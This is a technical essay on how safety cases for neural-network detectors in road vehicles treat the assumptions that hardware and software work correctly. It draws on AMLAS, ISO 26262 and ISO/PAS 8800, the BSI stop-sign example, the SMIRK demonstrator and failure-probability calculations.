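# The no-hardware-fault and no-software-fault assumptions in safety cases for neural networks

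## What the two assumptions say and why safety cases make them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Writing and reviewing safety cases is a central part of safety work in many industries. Engineers now also write them for systems that contain a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts using example data.

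Such a safety case is mostly about the learned model: where the data came from, how training went, how the model scored on tests, and how small changes in its input affect its output. This machine-learning-specific (ML-specific) argument usually depends on two assumptions that get far less space. The no-hardware-fault assumption is that the physical computer carries out every operation and stores every value correctly. The no-software-fault assumption is that the conventional code that trains, tests, converts and runs the model does what its programmers intended.

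### A pedestrian detector as an example

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give a requirement for a self-driving car approaching a crossing. From 50 metres away, the car's detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions. Hawkins and colleagues then restate this requirement in terms engineers can check on images. Every box the network draws around a person may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.

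The top-level claim in this detector's safety case is that the detector meets its requirement in the stated environment. The bottom level is evidence, for example the results of a test on images not used in training. The argument connects the two by explaining why good results on those images are a reason to expect good results at a real crossing.

Engineers often draw all this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) defines the shapes in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, or "goal". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which explains how smaller claims support a bigger one; Hawkins and colleagues split theirs into the component's development and its deployment. A circle points to an item of evidence. A context box holds background, such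 as the description of the crossing, and an oval marked J gives the reason for a choice.

In GSN, an oval marked A is an assumption, which SCSC defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". "The computer and its software run the network correctly" would go in such an oval. An assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath that claim, and the author need not repeat it. Several pages of argument about data and testing can therefore depend on a single assumption near the top. SCSC also warns in the standard that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

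### Fault, error and failure

Both assumptions exclude faults, a term with a narrow meaning in dependability engineering. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

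Suppose a stray particle strikes a memory chip in the car and changes one bit of one weight. The disturbance is the fault, and the wrong weight is the error. A failure occurs if the detector then reports that a crossing is empty when a person is on it. Many errors never cause a failure, because the changed weight has little effect or because the car reloads its network before anyone steps onto a crossing.

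Usage of "error" and "fault" varies. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows a standard in which an error can be a human action and a fault is its manifestation in software, which nearly reverses the order. Machine-learning researchers use "error" differently, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a working group with members from Airbus, Thales and Renault. In machine learning, it can mean the distance between the function a model has learned and the one it should have learned, so a model can have a large error even when the computer running it has no faults.

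### Three ways to miss the same pedestrian

The changed memory bit is a random hardware fault, a physical defect or disturbance that appears at an unpredictable time. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper on networks that process images, covers disturbances that alter the stored weights or the intermediate values computed from an image. Either kind of change can make the network classify a person as background.

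Suppose the hardware works, but the code in the car passes the camera image to the network with red and blue swapped. The network was trained on images with the colours in the right order, so it misses a pedestrian in a red coat. This is a systematic fault, a design or coding mistake that recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Every car with that software will miss that pedestrian in that light. Khlaaf gives the less obvious example of two threads of a program that wrongly access a shared variable at the same moment. This fault can look random from outside, but it is caused by the design and only a change to the design removes it.

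A neural network can also fail when neither its hardware nor its software has a fault. For example, it can miss a pedestrian at dusk because its training images contained few people at dusk. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming of the intended function itself. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on automated driving, distinguishes insufficient specification from insufficient performance. A specification is insufficient if, say, nobody wrote down that people in wheelchairs count as pedestrians. The dusk case is one of insufficient performance, and dusk is the triggering condition, the circumstance that brings out the shortcoming.

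The person on the crossing cannot tell these failures apart, but replaying the recorded images can help an engineer do so. A passing memory fault will normally vanish on the second run. The swapped colours will recur on every car, but disappear when the engineer runs the original trained model with correct image-handling code. The dusk problem will recur wherever the trained model is run. Some causes are still hard to classify. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy arranged by root cause, includes a cracked lens that lets moisture condense, which is partly a hardware fault and partly an effect of the weather.

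### How much each premise covers

The no-hardware-fault assumption rules out the flipped bit, the no-software-fault assumption rules out the swapped colours, and the ML-specific argument covers the dusk case. A chip design mistake is a systematic fault, but the no-hardware-fault assumption rules it out too, because it makes the computer carry out some operation incorrectly.

Each assumption also covers several stages of the model's life. Avižienis and colleagues count the developers' tools and test facilities as sources of faults, separately from the environment where the finished system runs. A neural network also goes through conversion, in which engineers turn the trained model into the deployed model, the program that runs on the final execution platform (the hardware, compiler, libraries and surrounding code). The table gives an invented example of what could go wrong at each stage.

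| Stage | Hardware fault | Software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A processor returns wrong sums, and training settles on different weights | A loading script attaches labels to the wrong images |
| Testing | A memory fault corrupts the stored results | A scoring script counts missed pedestrians as found |
| Conversion | A bit changes while a machine writes the model file | The converter drops an operation that it does not support |
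| Operation | A bit changes in a weight inside the car | Camera code swaps two colours |

So "we assume no hardware or software faults" is at least eight assumptions about different machines and code, often controlled by different organisations. A fault in operation impairs the detector itself, while a fault in testing makes the evidence less reliable but leaves the detector unchanged. A training fault is often less harmful to the argument than it sounds, because the tests measure the model that training produced, including any effects of the fault. The fault goes undetected where the tests do not cover its effects, or where training and testing share the faulty code.

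Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to check their assumptions about the target hardware when they integrate the model, though their example is a processor too weak for the network, not one that computes incorrectly. Their argument pattern also includes the claim that the test platform sufficiently represents the platform in the vehicle, but they leave it undeveloped.

Taken literally, both assumptions are too strong for any real fleet of computers over years of use. The conclusion requires only that undetected dangerous faults be rare compared with the risk that the safety case allows. Supporting that weaker assumption requires an estimate of how often such faults occur, which a bare claim of "no faults" does not include.

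### Why authors make the premises

The simplest reason for these assumptions is that other safety work already covers hardware and software faults. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018), which adapts the older general standard IEC 61508, addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, including both systematic failures and random hardware failures. An author who assumes that the hardware and software work correctly may therefore mean that another team will argue for this under ISO 26262. Hawkins and colleagues limit their method to the ML component and tell readers not to use it without other standards. Delseny and colleagues also leave out how engineers implement a model in software and hardware, though they note that implementation raises concerns about floating-point arithmetic and response times.

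Separating the causes also makes each easier to analyse. Hardware engineers can measure how often a component breaks and use mean times between failures. Khlaaf argues that this approach does not carry over to software or learned models, because their failures come from the design, and that looking for random failures in them will miss the design problems. The frequency of a functional insufficiency depends on what the car encounters on the road. A single estimate covering all three causes would be hard to interpret.

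The separation works only if someone analyses the faults that the safety case assumes away, and if that analysis applies to the network in question. A hardware team can certify a chip for general use without learning what a wrong weight does to a particular detector.

The remaining reason is that learned behaviour was the part nobody knew how to argue about. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined where the first edition's treatment of software fails for a learned component. They found that some faults that look peculiar to neural networks are ordinary. For example, they call a random change to a neuron's connection in a working network "a conventional fault" in the software that runs the network. (A flipped memory bit could produce the same symptom.) Faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to machine learning.

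They found that any of these faults can only make such a component give a wrong output for some input, which is also how most ordinary software fails. They concluded that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis applies. The conflict with the standard arises earlier, at specification. ISO 26262 assumes a full specification of each component, against which engineers can verify each step of the design. A training set used in place of the specification is always incomplete, and for a concept like "pedestrian" a complete specification may be impossible.

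Salay and colleagues also checked the standard's software techniques. Of the 75 techniques, 34 concern individual components, and about 40% of those do not apply to a learned component. A rule against reusing variable names, for example, has no counterpart in a trained network. Others apply unchanged, including fault injection, the deliberate introduction of faults to measure their effects. In a network, this can mean breaking links or changing weights at random. Their analysis is a good reason to put most new effort into data and training, but a weaker reason to stop thinking about the platform, because it shows which category a scrambled neuron belongs to but not how much harm one does.

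### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) builds on the fault–error–failure scheme and shows where the two assumptions fit. In the main chain, a cause such as limited training data leaves an insufficiency in the model. A triggering condition in the input exposes this insufficiency, and the model gives an erroneous output. The system can then act unsafely unless a post-processing step, such as a plausibility check or a comparison with radar, catches the output. Burton notes that a similar chain starts from hardware or software faults in the execution platform, but he assigns that chain to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 and does not pursue it in detail.

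Both chains end in a wrong output, so a check on the outputs may catch some errors from either. But a test showing that the check catches dusk errors doesn't show that it catches errors caused by flipped bits. The check may also run on the same faulty computer as the network.

Burton states the safety condition as a contract:

for every input *i*: A(*i*) ⇒ G(*i*, M(*i*))

Here M is the ML system, M(*i*) is its output for input *i*, and G is the guarantee, for instance a sufficiently accurate box around each pedestrian. A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and the technical context. Nobody can check every input, so Burton instead uses a measured failure rate λ, the share of inputs satisfying A for which the guarantee fails. The system passes if 1 − λ exceeds a chosen threshold. With 30 failures in 10,000 images that satisfy A, λ is 0.003 and 1 − λ is 0.997, so the system passes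 at a threshold of 0.99 but fails at 0.999. This measure treats all inputs as equally likely, which Burton acknowledges is a simplification.

The assumption that the computer works belongs in A, as part of the technical context. If the computer is faulty, A is false and the contract's guarantee does not apply. The measured λ does not apply either, because M(*i*) depends only on the input, and a car with a corrupted weight computes a different function, which the testers did not measure. Burton says that developers need additional arguments to show that the assumptions hold and continue to hold in operation, but does not cover those arguments.

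### When a premise turns out to be false

Logicians separate two ways in which an argument can be good. In the definitions of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. The detector's safety case, stripped down, looks like this:

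1. The trained model meets the requirement in the stated environment.
2. In the car, the computer and its code reproduce the trained model's outputs.
3. Therefore the detector in the car meets the requirement.

The argument is valid, but if a converter has silently dropped an operation and changed the outputs, line 2 is false and the argument is unsound. The detector may still meet its requirement, because the change may affect only outputs that the requirement allows to vary, or the altered network may happen to do just as well. However, the argument no longer gives a reason to believe line 3. An assessor who learns of the fault should withdraw any approval that rested on this argument, but should not claim that the car misses pedestrians before somebody has tested it.

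Omitting line 2 does not solve the problem, because the argument is then invalid and readers can no longer see the claim they might have challenged. Such gaps are easy to overlook in prose. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) translated part of an assurance case for a pedestrian detector into formal proof obligations and found through theorem proving that they needed to add missing claims.

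The evidence in real safety cases is never certain, so pure deduction fits them imperfectly. As a compromise, Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, proposes that assessors weigh each piece of evidence, accept what it supports if it passes some threshold of credibility, and then reason deductively. A no-fault premise in an oval has no evidence to weigh. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, leave the checking of assumptions to human judgement, which they describe as fallible and prone to confirmation bias, and they recommend vigorous, sceptical debate as the best defence. To check the two premises, a reviewer therefore has to think to ask about the memory, the converter and the scoring script.

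## Two published safety cases for road-vehicle detectors

Three ISO documents cover different parts of the safety work on a road-vehicle detector. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of the hardware and software. ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and adds requirements on the data, training and testing of learned components.

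The second edition of ISO 26262 was published in 2018. ISO issued SOTIF in 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that may later become a standard, and made it a full standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800 was still a PAS in January 2025.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British Standards Institution (BSI), lists two requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 that mark its boundary with ISO 26262. First, developers must fulfil ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults pose no unreasonable risk. Second, they must identify the differences between the development environment and the environment where the system will run, and evaluate how those differences could affect the safety requirements.

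A converter that silently drops an operation falls under both ISO 26262, because the converter has a systematic fault, and ISO/PAS 8800, because the deployed model then differs from the trained one. This overlap is useful if two teams examine the converter, but it goes unexamined if each team expects the other to do it.

### An argument from 2017

Safety engineers divided the work this way before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) outlined a safety case for a neural network that finds objects in camera images for a collision-avoidance system. Their top-level claim is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in the detector is acceptable. They write that systematic failures and random hardware faults also need an argument, perhaps based on ISO 26262, but leave it outside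 the paper's scope.

They list three typical assumptions: how often each kind of object appears on the road, whether the camera's images are good enough, and whether the chosen type of network can reach the required performance. They do not list the assumption that the computer works correctly, and they do not need to, because a claim about functional insufficiencies can be true of a car whose computer memory is failing.

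Five goals support the top-level claim. Four concern the training data, changes in the surroundings, consistent behaviour in critical situations, and changes to the rest of the vehicle. The fifth is that the detector is robust against differences between its training and execution platforms. Burton and colleagues explain that image filters and buffers process a picture before the network receives it, and that these may differ between the laboratory and the car. A network can come to depend on a quirk of the laboratory's filters without anyone noticing. Burton and colleagues also want developers to understand faults in the training environment, such as software defects in open-source training libraries.

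So the scope statement excludes systematic faults, but this goal covers some of them. The two are compatible if the exclusion applies to faults in the finished vehicle and the goal applies to faults that shaped the model earlier, but the paper does not make this distinction. The evidence it describes is mostly about data and the network's outputs. The closest it comes to a platform check is testing in the complete vehicle, which the paper calls for to validate every assumption made during development.

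### The BSI stop-sign detector

In the BSI example, a self-driving car has to recognise stop signs. A camera sends frames to pre-processing code, which adjusts their light levels and resizes them. A neural network then draws boxes around objects and labels them. Other software combines these results with information from other channels, tracks the objects around the car and decides when to brake.

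Hawkins begins with the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers combine this with the number of signs they expect, the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to work out how often the network must succeed on single frames. The example leaves out the intermediate figures and arrives at three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** the detector finds a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
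- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, the detector reports one in less than 1% of frames.
- **SR3:** the detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Developers cannot train a network directly on these, so Hawkins translates them into a single score, mean average precision, which combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The network must score at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. A score of 0.90 does not by itself imply detection in 95% of frames, and Hawkins asks developers to justify the threshold.

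The argument has five parts, covering the safety requirements, their translation, the data, the development of the model and its verification. The data are about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, taken on German roads. The developers removed signs that British roads do not have and started training from the weights of a network that an autonomous truck had used. People who took no part in development assembled the verification images. In tests with artificial haze, the network kept its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

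Hawkins makes both no-fault assumptions in one sentence of the introduction. The example focuses on errors from functional insufficiencies, and assumes that risks from random hardware failures or systematic faults in the execution platform are "addressed elsewhere". Hawkins does not identify the other document, but given the requirement to fulfil ISO 26262, it may be one produced for that standard.

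The sentence covers less than it seems to, because it mentions only the execution platform. It does not exclude a scoring script that counts missed signs as found, since that script runs on a developer's computer. The five-part argument does not deal with such a script either. The example also stops at verification of the network, before deployment. It compares the camera that took the training images with the camera on the car and finds their performance comparable, but it does not compare the computers.

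The requirements also do not include the exclusion. SR1 requires detection in 95% of frames, whatever the reason for the misses. Good test results support SR1 for the car only if the car's computer reproduces them, so using the argument to show that SR1 holds turns the scope exclusion into an assumption.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends the same stop-sign example to deployment. It describes the current form of AMLAS, the University of York method that also supplied the pedestrian-crossing example. Developers keep a log of deployment assumptions, covering the hardware, sensors and software libraries. They must then support a claim that the safety requirements will still be met despite any departure from those assumptions.

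In the example, the car's computer is identical to the one in the log, but the library is different. The developers trained the network with TensorFlow, and the car needs TensorFlow Lite, a smaller library that requires the weights to be stored at lower precision. Paterson and colleagues therefore have them repeat the verification tests on the deployment hardware and check SR1, SR2 and SR3. Repeating the tests would reveal a converter that drops an operation, if the omission changes the results on the test images. It would not reveal a faulty scoring script used in both test runs, or show whether a memory chip will fail two years later.

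### SMIRK, an open demonstrator

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that RISE Research Institutes of Sweden and several companies built as a subject for safety research. Its developers published the code, the data and a safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the developers forbid its use in real vehicles.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how SMIRK works. A simulated radar detects objects ahead. If the car would hit one within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network to detect a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks the detection, using a second network to reject images unlike the training data and a set of rules to reject physical impossibilities, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes. The conditions are deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight,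 a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Even so, the safety case is large, with all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes, including requirements, datasets, development logs, test results and argument diagrams. Engineers from a company that had no part in developing the network tested it on 208,884 new images. The table gives the main limits and the results with the safety cage switched on.

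| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 2.3% |

In the last row, the written requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to have more, but the test used a limit of 3%. SMIRK's result was 2.3%, so it passed the test but does not meet the written requirement.

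Borg and colleagues also ran the whole system in the simulator. The system braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The system never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes in the remaining 13 scenarios.

In the project's code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*, the developers assume that the development work outside machine learning "fulfills all aspects of ISO 26262", including its processes, practices and tools. They use open-source software from other organisations, provide no safety assurance for external tools, and assume that the development organisation can provide it.

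This assumption replaces a lot of the evidence that ISO 26262 requires. To comply, a manufacturer would have to estimate how often the hardware fails dangerously, show that it had designed and tested the conventional code to the required standard, and justify its confidence in any software tool whose mistakes could reach the product. SMIRK's tools and components include the detection framework YOLOv5, the machine-learning library PyTorch and the library behind the safety cage. The developers wrote unit tests for their own code, but the paper does not describe them.

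The simulator also supplies the labels used as correct answers in both training and testing. Borg and colleagues treat these labels as accurate because they come from the simulator. A labelling fault would therefore train the network to give wrong answers that testing would then count as correct. In one example image, Borg and colleagues question the simulator's box around a pedestrian, which a single pixel below the visible arm had probably stretched.

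The paper's one formal assumption is that the earlier safety process defined the detector's requirements correctly. The paper does not repeat the repository's ISO 26262 assumption. It also claims that the test platform represents the operational platform, and cites the verification log as evidence. Its account of that log covers the choice of test images, the scoring method and the independence of the testers, but does not compare the platforms. The claim is plausible while SMIRK is tested and used in the same simulator, but it would need evidence if SMIRK were used in a car.

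### Four ways of handling a premise

These documents handle the assumption of a working platform in four ways.

| Method | Example | If the platform turns out to be faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Burton and colleagues limit the top-level claim to functional insufficiencies | The claim can still be true, but it does not cover the fault |
| Named assumption | RISE assumes compliance with ISO 26262 | The argument fails, and readers can see why |
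| Claim passed to another argument | ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to fulfil ISO 26262 | The other argument should have covered the fault, and reviewers can check whether it did |
| Silence | Borg and colleagues do not say that the conventional code is assumed to work | The argument fails, and readers have had no warning |

A scope exclusion is logically the safest option because it narrows the conclusion, but people tend to remember the conclusion without the restriction. A manager who reads that the detector's risk is acceptable may not notice that this covers only the risk from functional insufficiencies.

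Of the four, only passing the claim on to another argument leads to evidence, and only if that argument exists and establishes what the first one needs. An ISO 26262 team might show that a chip's rate of dangerous failures is below a target, but SR1 is about the share of frames in which the car detects a sign, so somebody has to connect the two. The BSI example both excludes platform faults from its scope and assumes that another argument covers them.

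### Challenging a premise with defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-argument templates at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The templates come with lists of defeaters, which are reasons why a claim may be false or poorly supported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it without concluding that it is false.

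A safety case might claim that the car's computer runs the stop-sign detector correctly. A log showing that the camera software delivered the same frozen image for three seconds would be a rebutting defeater. Finding that the car's memory has no error detection would be an undercutting defeater, since the memory may be working perfectly but nobody would know if it were not. In either case, the author has to add evidence, change the design or explain why the defeater does not apply.

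In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues list defeaters for a learned sensor with a "guard", a simpler component that checks it. Several apply to the no-fault assumptions. The implementation may be wrong, perhaps because of a library, and they suggest more verification in response. The sensor and the guard may fail from a common cause, which developers can counter by giving them different inputs or separate computers. A faulty component may also send different values to different recipients, so they recommend an explicit fault model, which describes the faults that the design must tolerate. They say that their templates do not cover assurance of the platforms on which learned components run, although they consider it important, so a reviewer has to write many of the relevant defeaters from scratch.

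Which challenge is useful depends on how the author handled the premise. The BSI example excludes platform faults from its scope, so a reviewer can ask for the document that addresses them. If nobody can produce one, that is an undercutting defeater for any claim that the whole detector meets SR1. If there is one, the reviewer can check that it covers this network running on this computer with this version of the library.

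Naming an assumption lets a reviewer challenge it specifically. SMIRK's developers assume that their practices comply with ISO 26262, but Borg and colleagues write that Python, the language they used, is not ideal for safety-critical software and that a real vehicle would need another language. This is a strong defeater of that assumption from the project's own paper. It also means that tests of the Python code would not be evidence about the code in a car.

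Where the author leaves the claim to another argument, as Paterson and colleagues do with their claim about differences in deployment hardware and software, the reviewer should check whether that argument establishes everything the first one relies on. The second test run in their example covers the platform on the day of the test, but SR1 has to hold for the life of the car.

An unstated assumption is the hardest to challenge, because the reviewer must first write the missing claim. The reviewer can go through training, testing, conversion and operation, and ask what the argument assumes about the hardware and the code at each stage. Bloomfield and colleagues offer another method, which is to separate the claim that a piece of evidence shows a certain result from the claim that the evidence is trustworthy. If a faulty scoring script produces a report that shows a pass, the first claim is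 still true but the second is false.

### The stop-sign requirement with faults included

A small calculation shows what the BSI example's assumption can hide. Suppose a network detects the sign in 95.5% of test frames, which satisfies SR1. In the car, a fault blanks 1% of frames at random, and the network finds nothing in a blank frame. The share of frames with a detection is then

0.955 × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.945

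The detector in the car reaches about 94.5% and fails SR1, although the test result was correct and the network has not changed. The margin is so small that the detector fails if more than about 0.5% of frames, or one in 190, are blank. A fault rate of 1% would be very high for random memory errors, but overloaded or badly written camera software could plausibly drop that many frames.

SR1 counts frames, whereas the danger comes from missing the sign altogether. Suppose that the car gets ten frames of each sign and stops if the network finds the sign in any of them. If the network misses each frame with probability *m*, independently of the others, and a lasting fault blanks all ten frames with probability *q*, then

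P(sign missed) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *m*¹⁰

A detector that only just satisfies SR1 has *m* = 0.05. The table compares a fault that blanks scattered frames with a much rarer one that lasts for the whole approach to a sign.

| Fault | Frames with a detection | Chance of missing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1% of frames go blank at random | 94.05% | About 1 in 2 trillion |
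| All ten frames go blank on one approach in a million | 94.9999% | About 1 in a million |

The scattered fault clearly breaks SR1 but makes a missed sign only about six times as likely. The lasting fault makes a missed sign about ten million times as likely, even though it barely changes the share of frames with a detection. Extra frames would not help with the lasting fault, because they reduce *m*¹⁰ but do not change *q*. A frozen image buffer could cause such a fault, as could a badly corrupted weight that stays in memory until the car reloads the network.

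The figure of 1 in 10 trillion is unrealistically low, because misses are not independent even on perfect hardware. In testing, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres with the safety cage on. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but the testers counted 2.3%, roughly six times as many. The safety cage caused most of the misses. It wrongly rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians, and 2,546 of them showed the same simulated construction worker.

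Functional insufficiencies can therefore also last for a whole approach. If one stop sign in 10,000 is so overgrown that the network cannot recognise it in any frame, overgrowth will cause a hundred times as many missed signs as the one-in-a-million fault. Whether platform faults matter depends on how they compare with these lasting weaknesses of the model, and a requirement about single frames is not enough to make that comparison.

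The design of the surrounding system can also turn a brief fault into a lasting one. Once SMIRK's safety cage rejects an object, it rejects that object in every later frame. The developers chose this rule because their simulated roads never contain more than one object. But if one corrupted frame made a pedestrian look unfamiliar, SMIRK would ignore that pedestrian for the rest of the encounter.

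Burton and colleagues recommend checks that compare successive frames, which work best against errors that last only one frame. Detecting a persistent fault requires a check that depends on neither the same images nor the same computer, such as a comparison with a map of known stop signs, run on a separate processor.

It also calls for the safety case to limit how many misses platform faults may cause. Hawkins's derivation starts from the number of signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, and the developers could reserve part of that allowance for platform faults. If the vehicle may miss one sign in 100,000, for example, a lasting fault on one approach in a million uses up a tenth of the allowance. The team responsible for ISO 26262 would then have a specific limit to meet. The BSI example does not divide the allowance in this way.

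## A failure probability calculated for the model alone

Engineers can reserve part of a failure allowance for platform faults only if the safety argument is stated in probabilities. For systems that act only when called on, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails dangerously on one randomly chosen demand. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses the pfd as the main measure in a safety argument for neural networks and counts each camera image as a demand. Evidence from development gives an assessor some initial confidence that the pfd is low enough, and operational data then increases that confidence.

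### Generalisation error as the pfd

Zhao and colleagues equate the pfd with the network's generalisation error, the rate at which it gives wrong answers across all the inputs it could meet in use:

G = Σ 1[f_N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Op(x), summed over all inputs x

Here f_N(x) is the network's answer for input x, and f(x) is the correct answer. The bracketed term is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability that x is the next input in real use. G is therefore the total probability of the inputs the network gets wrong.

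Suppose a pedestrian detector gets 90% of its demands in daylight, where it is wrong once in 100,000 demands, and 10% at dusk, where it is wrong 41 times in 100,000. Its generalisation error is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.00041 = 0.00005. If the car moves to a place where 30% of demands come at dusk, the error rises to 0.00013, although the network has not changed.

Zhao and colleagues split the generalisation error into three parts. Bayes error is unavoidable, because some images are ambiguous even to people. Approximation error is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best one the chosen network design allows. Estimation error is the gap between that best network and the one training produced. All three are properties of a mathematical function, so they don't include errors made by a computer that calculates the function incorrectly.

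### Conservative Bayesian Inference

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which describes how likely the assessor considers each possible value of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) before seeing the operational data. Assessors seldom know enough to justify a complete prior. When the data contain few failures or none, an arbitrary choice of prior can largely determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI) needs only partial knowledge, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.00001. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and CBI finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved a theorem for this kind of partial knowledge. For a required pfd of 0.0001 and no failures in the data, it works as follows:

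1. The assessor states a confidence θ that the pfd is no higher than a value ε. Here θ is 0.9 and ε is 0.00001.
2. CBI places the whole 90% at exactly 0.00001, where a good system is least likely to get through many demands without failing.
3. It places the other 10% just above 0.0001, where an unacceptable system is most likely to get through them.
4. After *n* demands without a failure, Bayes' theorem weights each possibility by its chance of producing that record.

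With *b* for the required pfd, the guaranteed confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

A system with a pfd of 0.00001 has a 92% chance of handling 8,300 demands without failure, and one with a pfd just above 0.0001 has a 44% chance. An assessor who weights these chances by 0.9 and 0.1 goes from 90% to 95% confidence after 8,300 failure-free demands, and reaches 99% after about 26,600. An assessor who starts at 50% needs about 32,700 to reach 95%.

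Zhao and colleagues give an example of how an assessor could obtain θ and ε. A verification tool proves that the network's answer stays the same within a small region around each of many known inputs. If those answers are correct and the regions cover all but a fraction ε of the inputs the network will receive, the generalisation error is at most ε. The assessor expresses any doubts about this reasoning as 1 − θ, such as that the tool may be faulty or that two inputs in one region may have different correct labels.

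### What the authors assume about the computer

Zhao and colleagues assume that demands are independent and that the operational profile is constant, but they state no assumption about the execution platform. They say that independence implies a constant pfd, which they describe as "a frozen system in an unchanging environment". A computer with deteriorating memory is not frozen, but the only changes they discuss are updates and new environments. When they doubt the verification tool, they question the no-software-fault assumption, but only for a tool in the laboratory, not for the code in the car.

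The omission matters because the robustness proof is about the trained model, whereas the operational data may be about the model together with the platform it runs on. Zhao and colleagues use "pfd" for both, which is correct only if the platform adds no failures.

Dong, Huang and colleagues developed the approach further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input, which they describe as an extension of the pfd. To calculate it, they divide the input space into small cells and estimate how often real inputs will fall in each cell and how often the network is wrong there. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

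Dong and colleagues list seven numbered assumptions. These cover matters such as whether the data represent real use and whether all inputs in a cell have the same correct label, but not the platform. They come closest in a footnote, where they say that a real safety case also needs claims about "non-ML" parts, such as the quality of the code, and leave those claims to conventional methods. The footnote excludes software from their scope and does not mention hardware faults.

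Dong and colleagues also use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. Its lowest-level events can include misclassifications and propeller failures, so an engineer could add a computer crash as a separate event. But if a flipped bit makes the network misclassify an image, that failure counts as a misclassification, and the estimate for misclassification does not allow for it. They ran their experiments on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, while the underwater vehicle in their main case study carries a much smaller Nvidia Jetson Xavier.

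Some of these estimates are so precise or so small that even rare faults would matter. In an example with two-dimensional data, the estimated error probability is 0.004891, with a 97.5% confidence bound of 0.004899. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 and causes a misclassification 10% of the time would add about 0.00001, which is more than the gap between the estimate and the bound. For the region around one handwritten digit, the estimated error probability is about 2 × 10⁻²². A fault on one input in a trillion, with the same 10% chance of misclassification, would add about 500 million times that estimate. These figures can describe the trained model, but a safety case should not use them as failure rates of a physical device.

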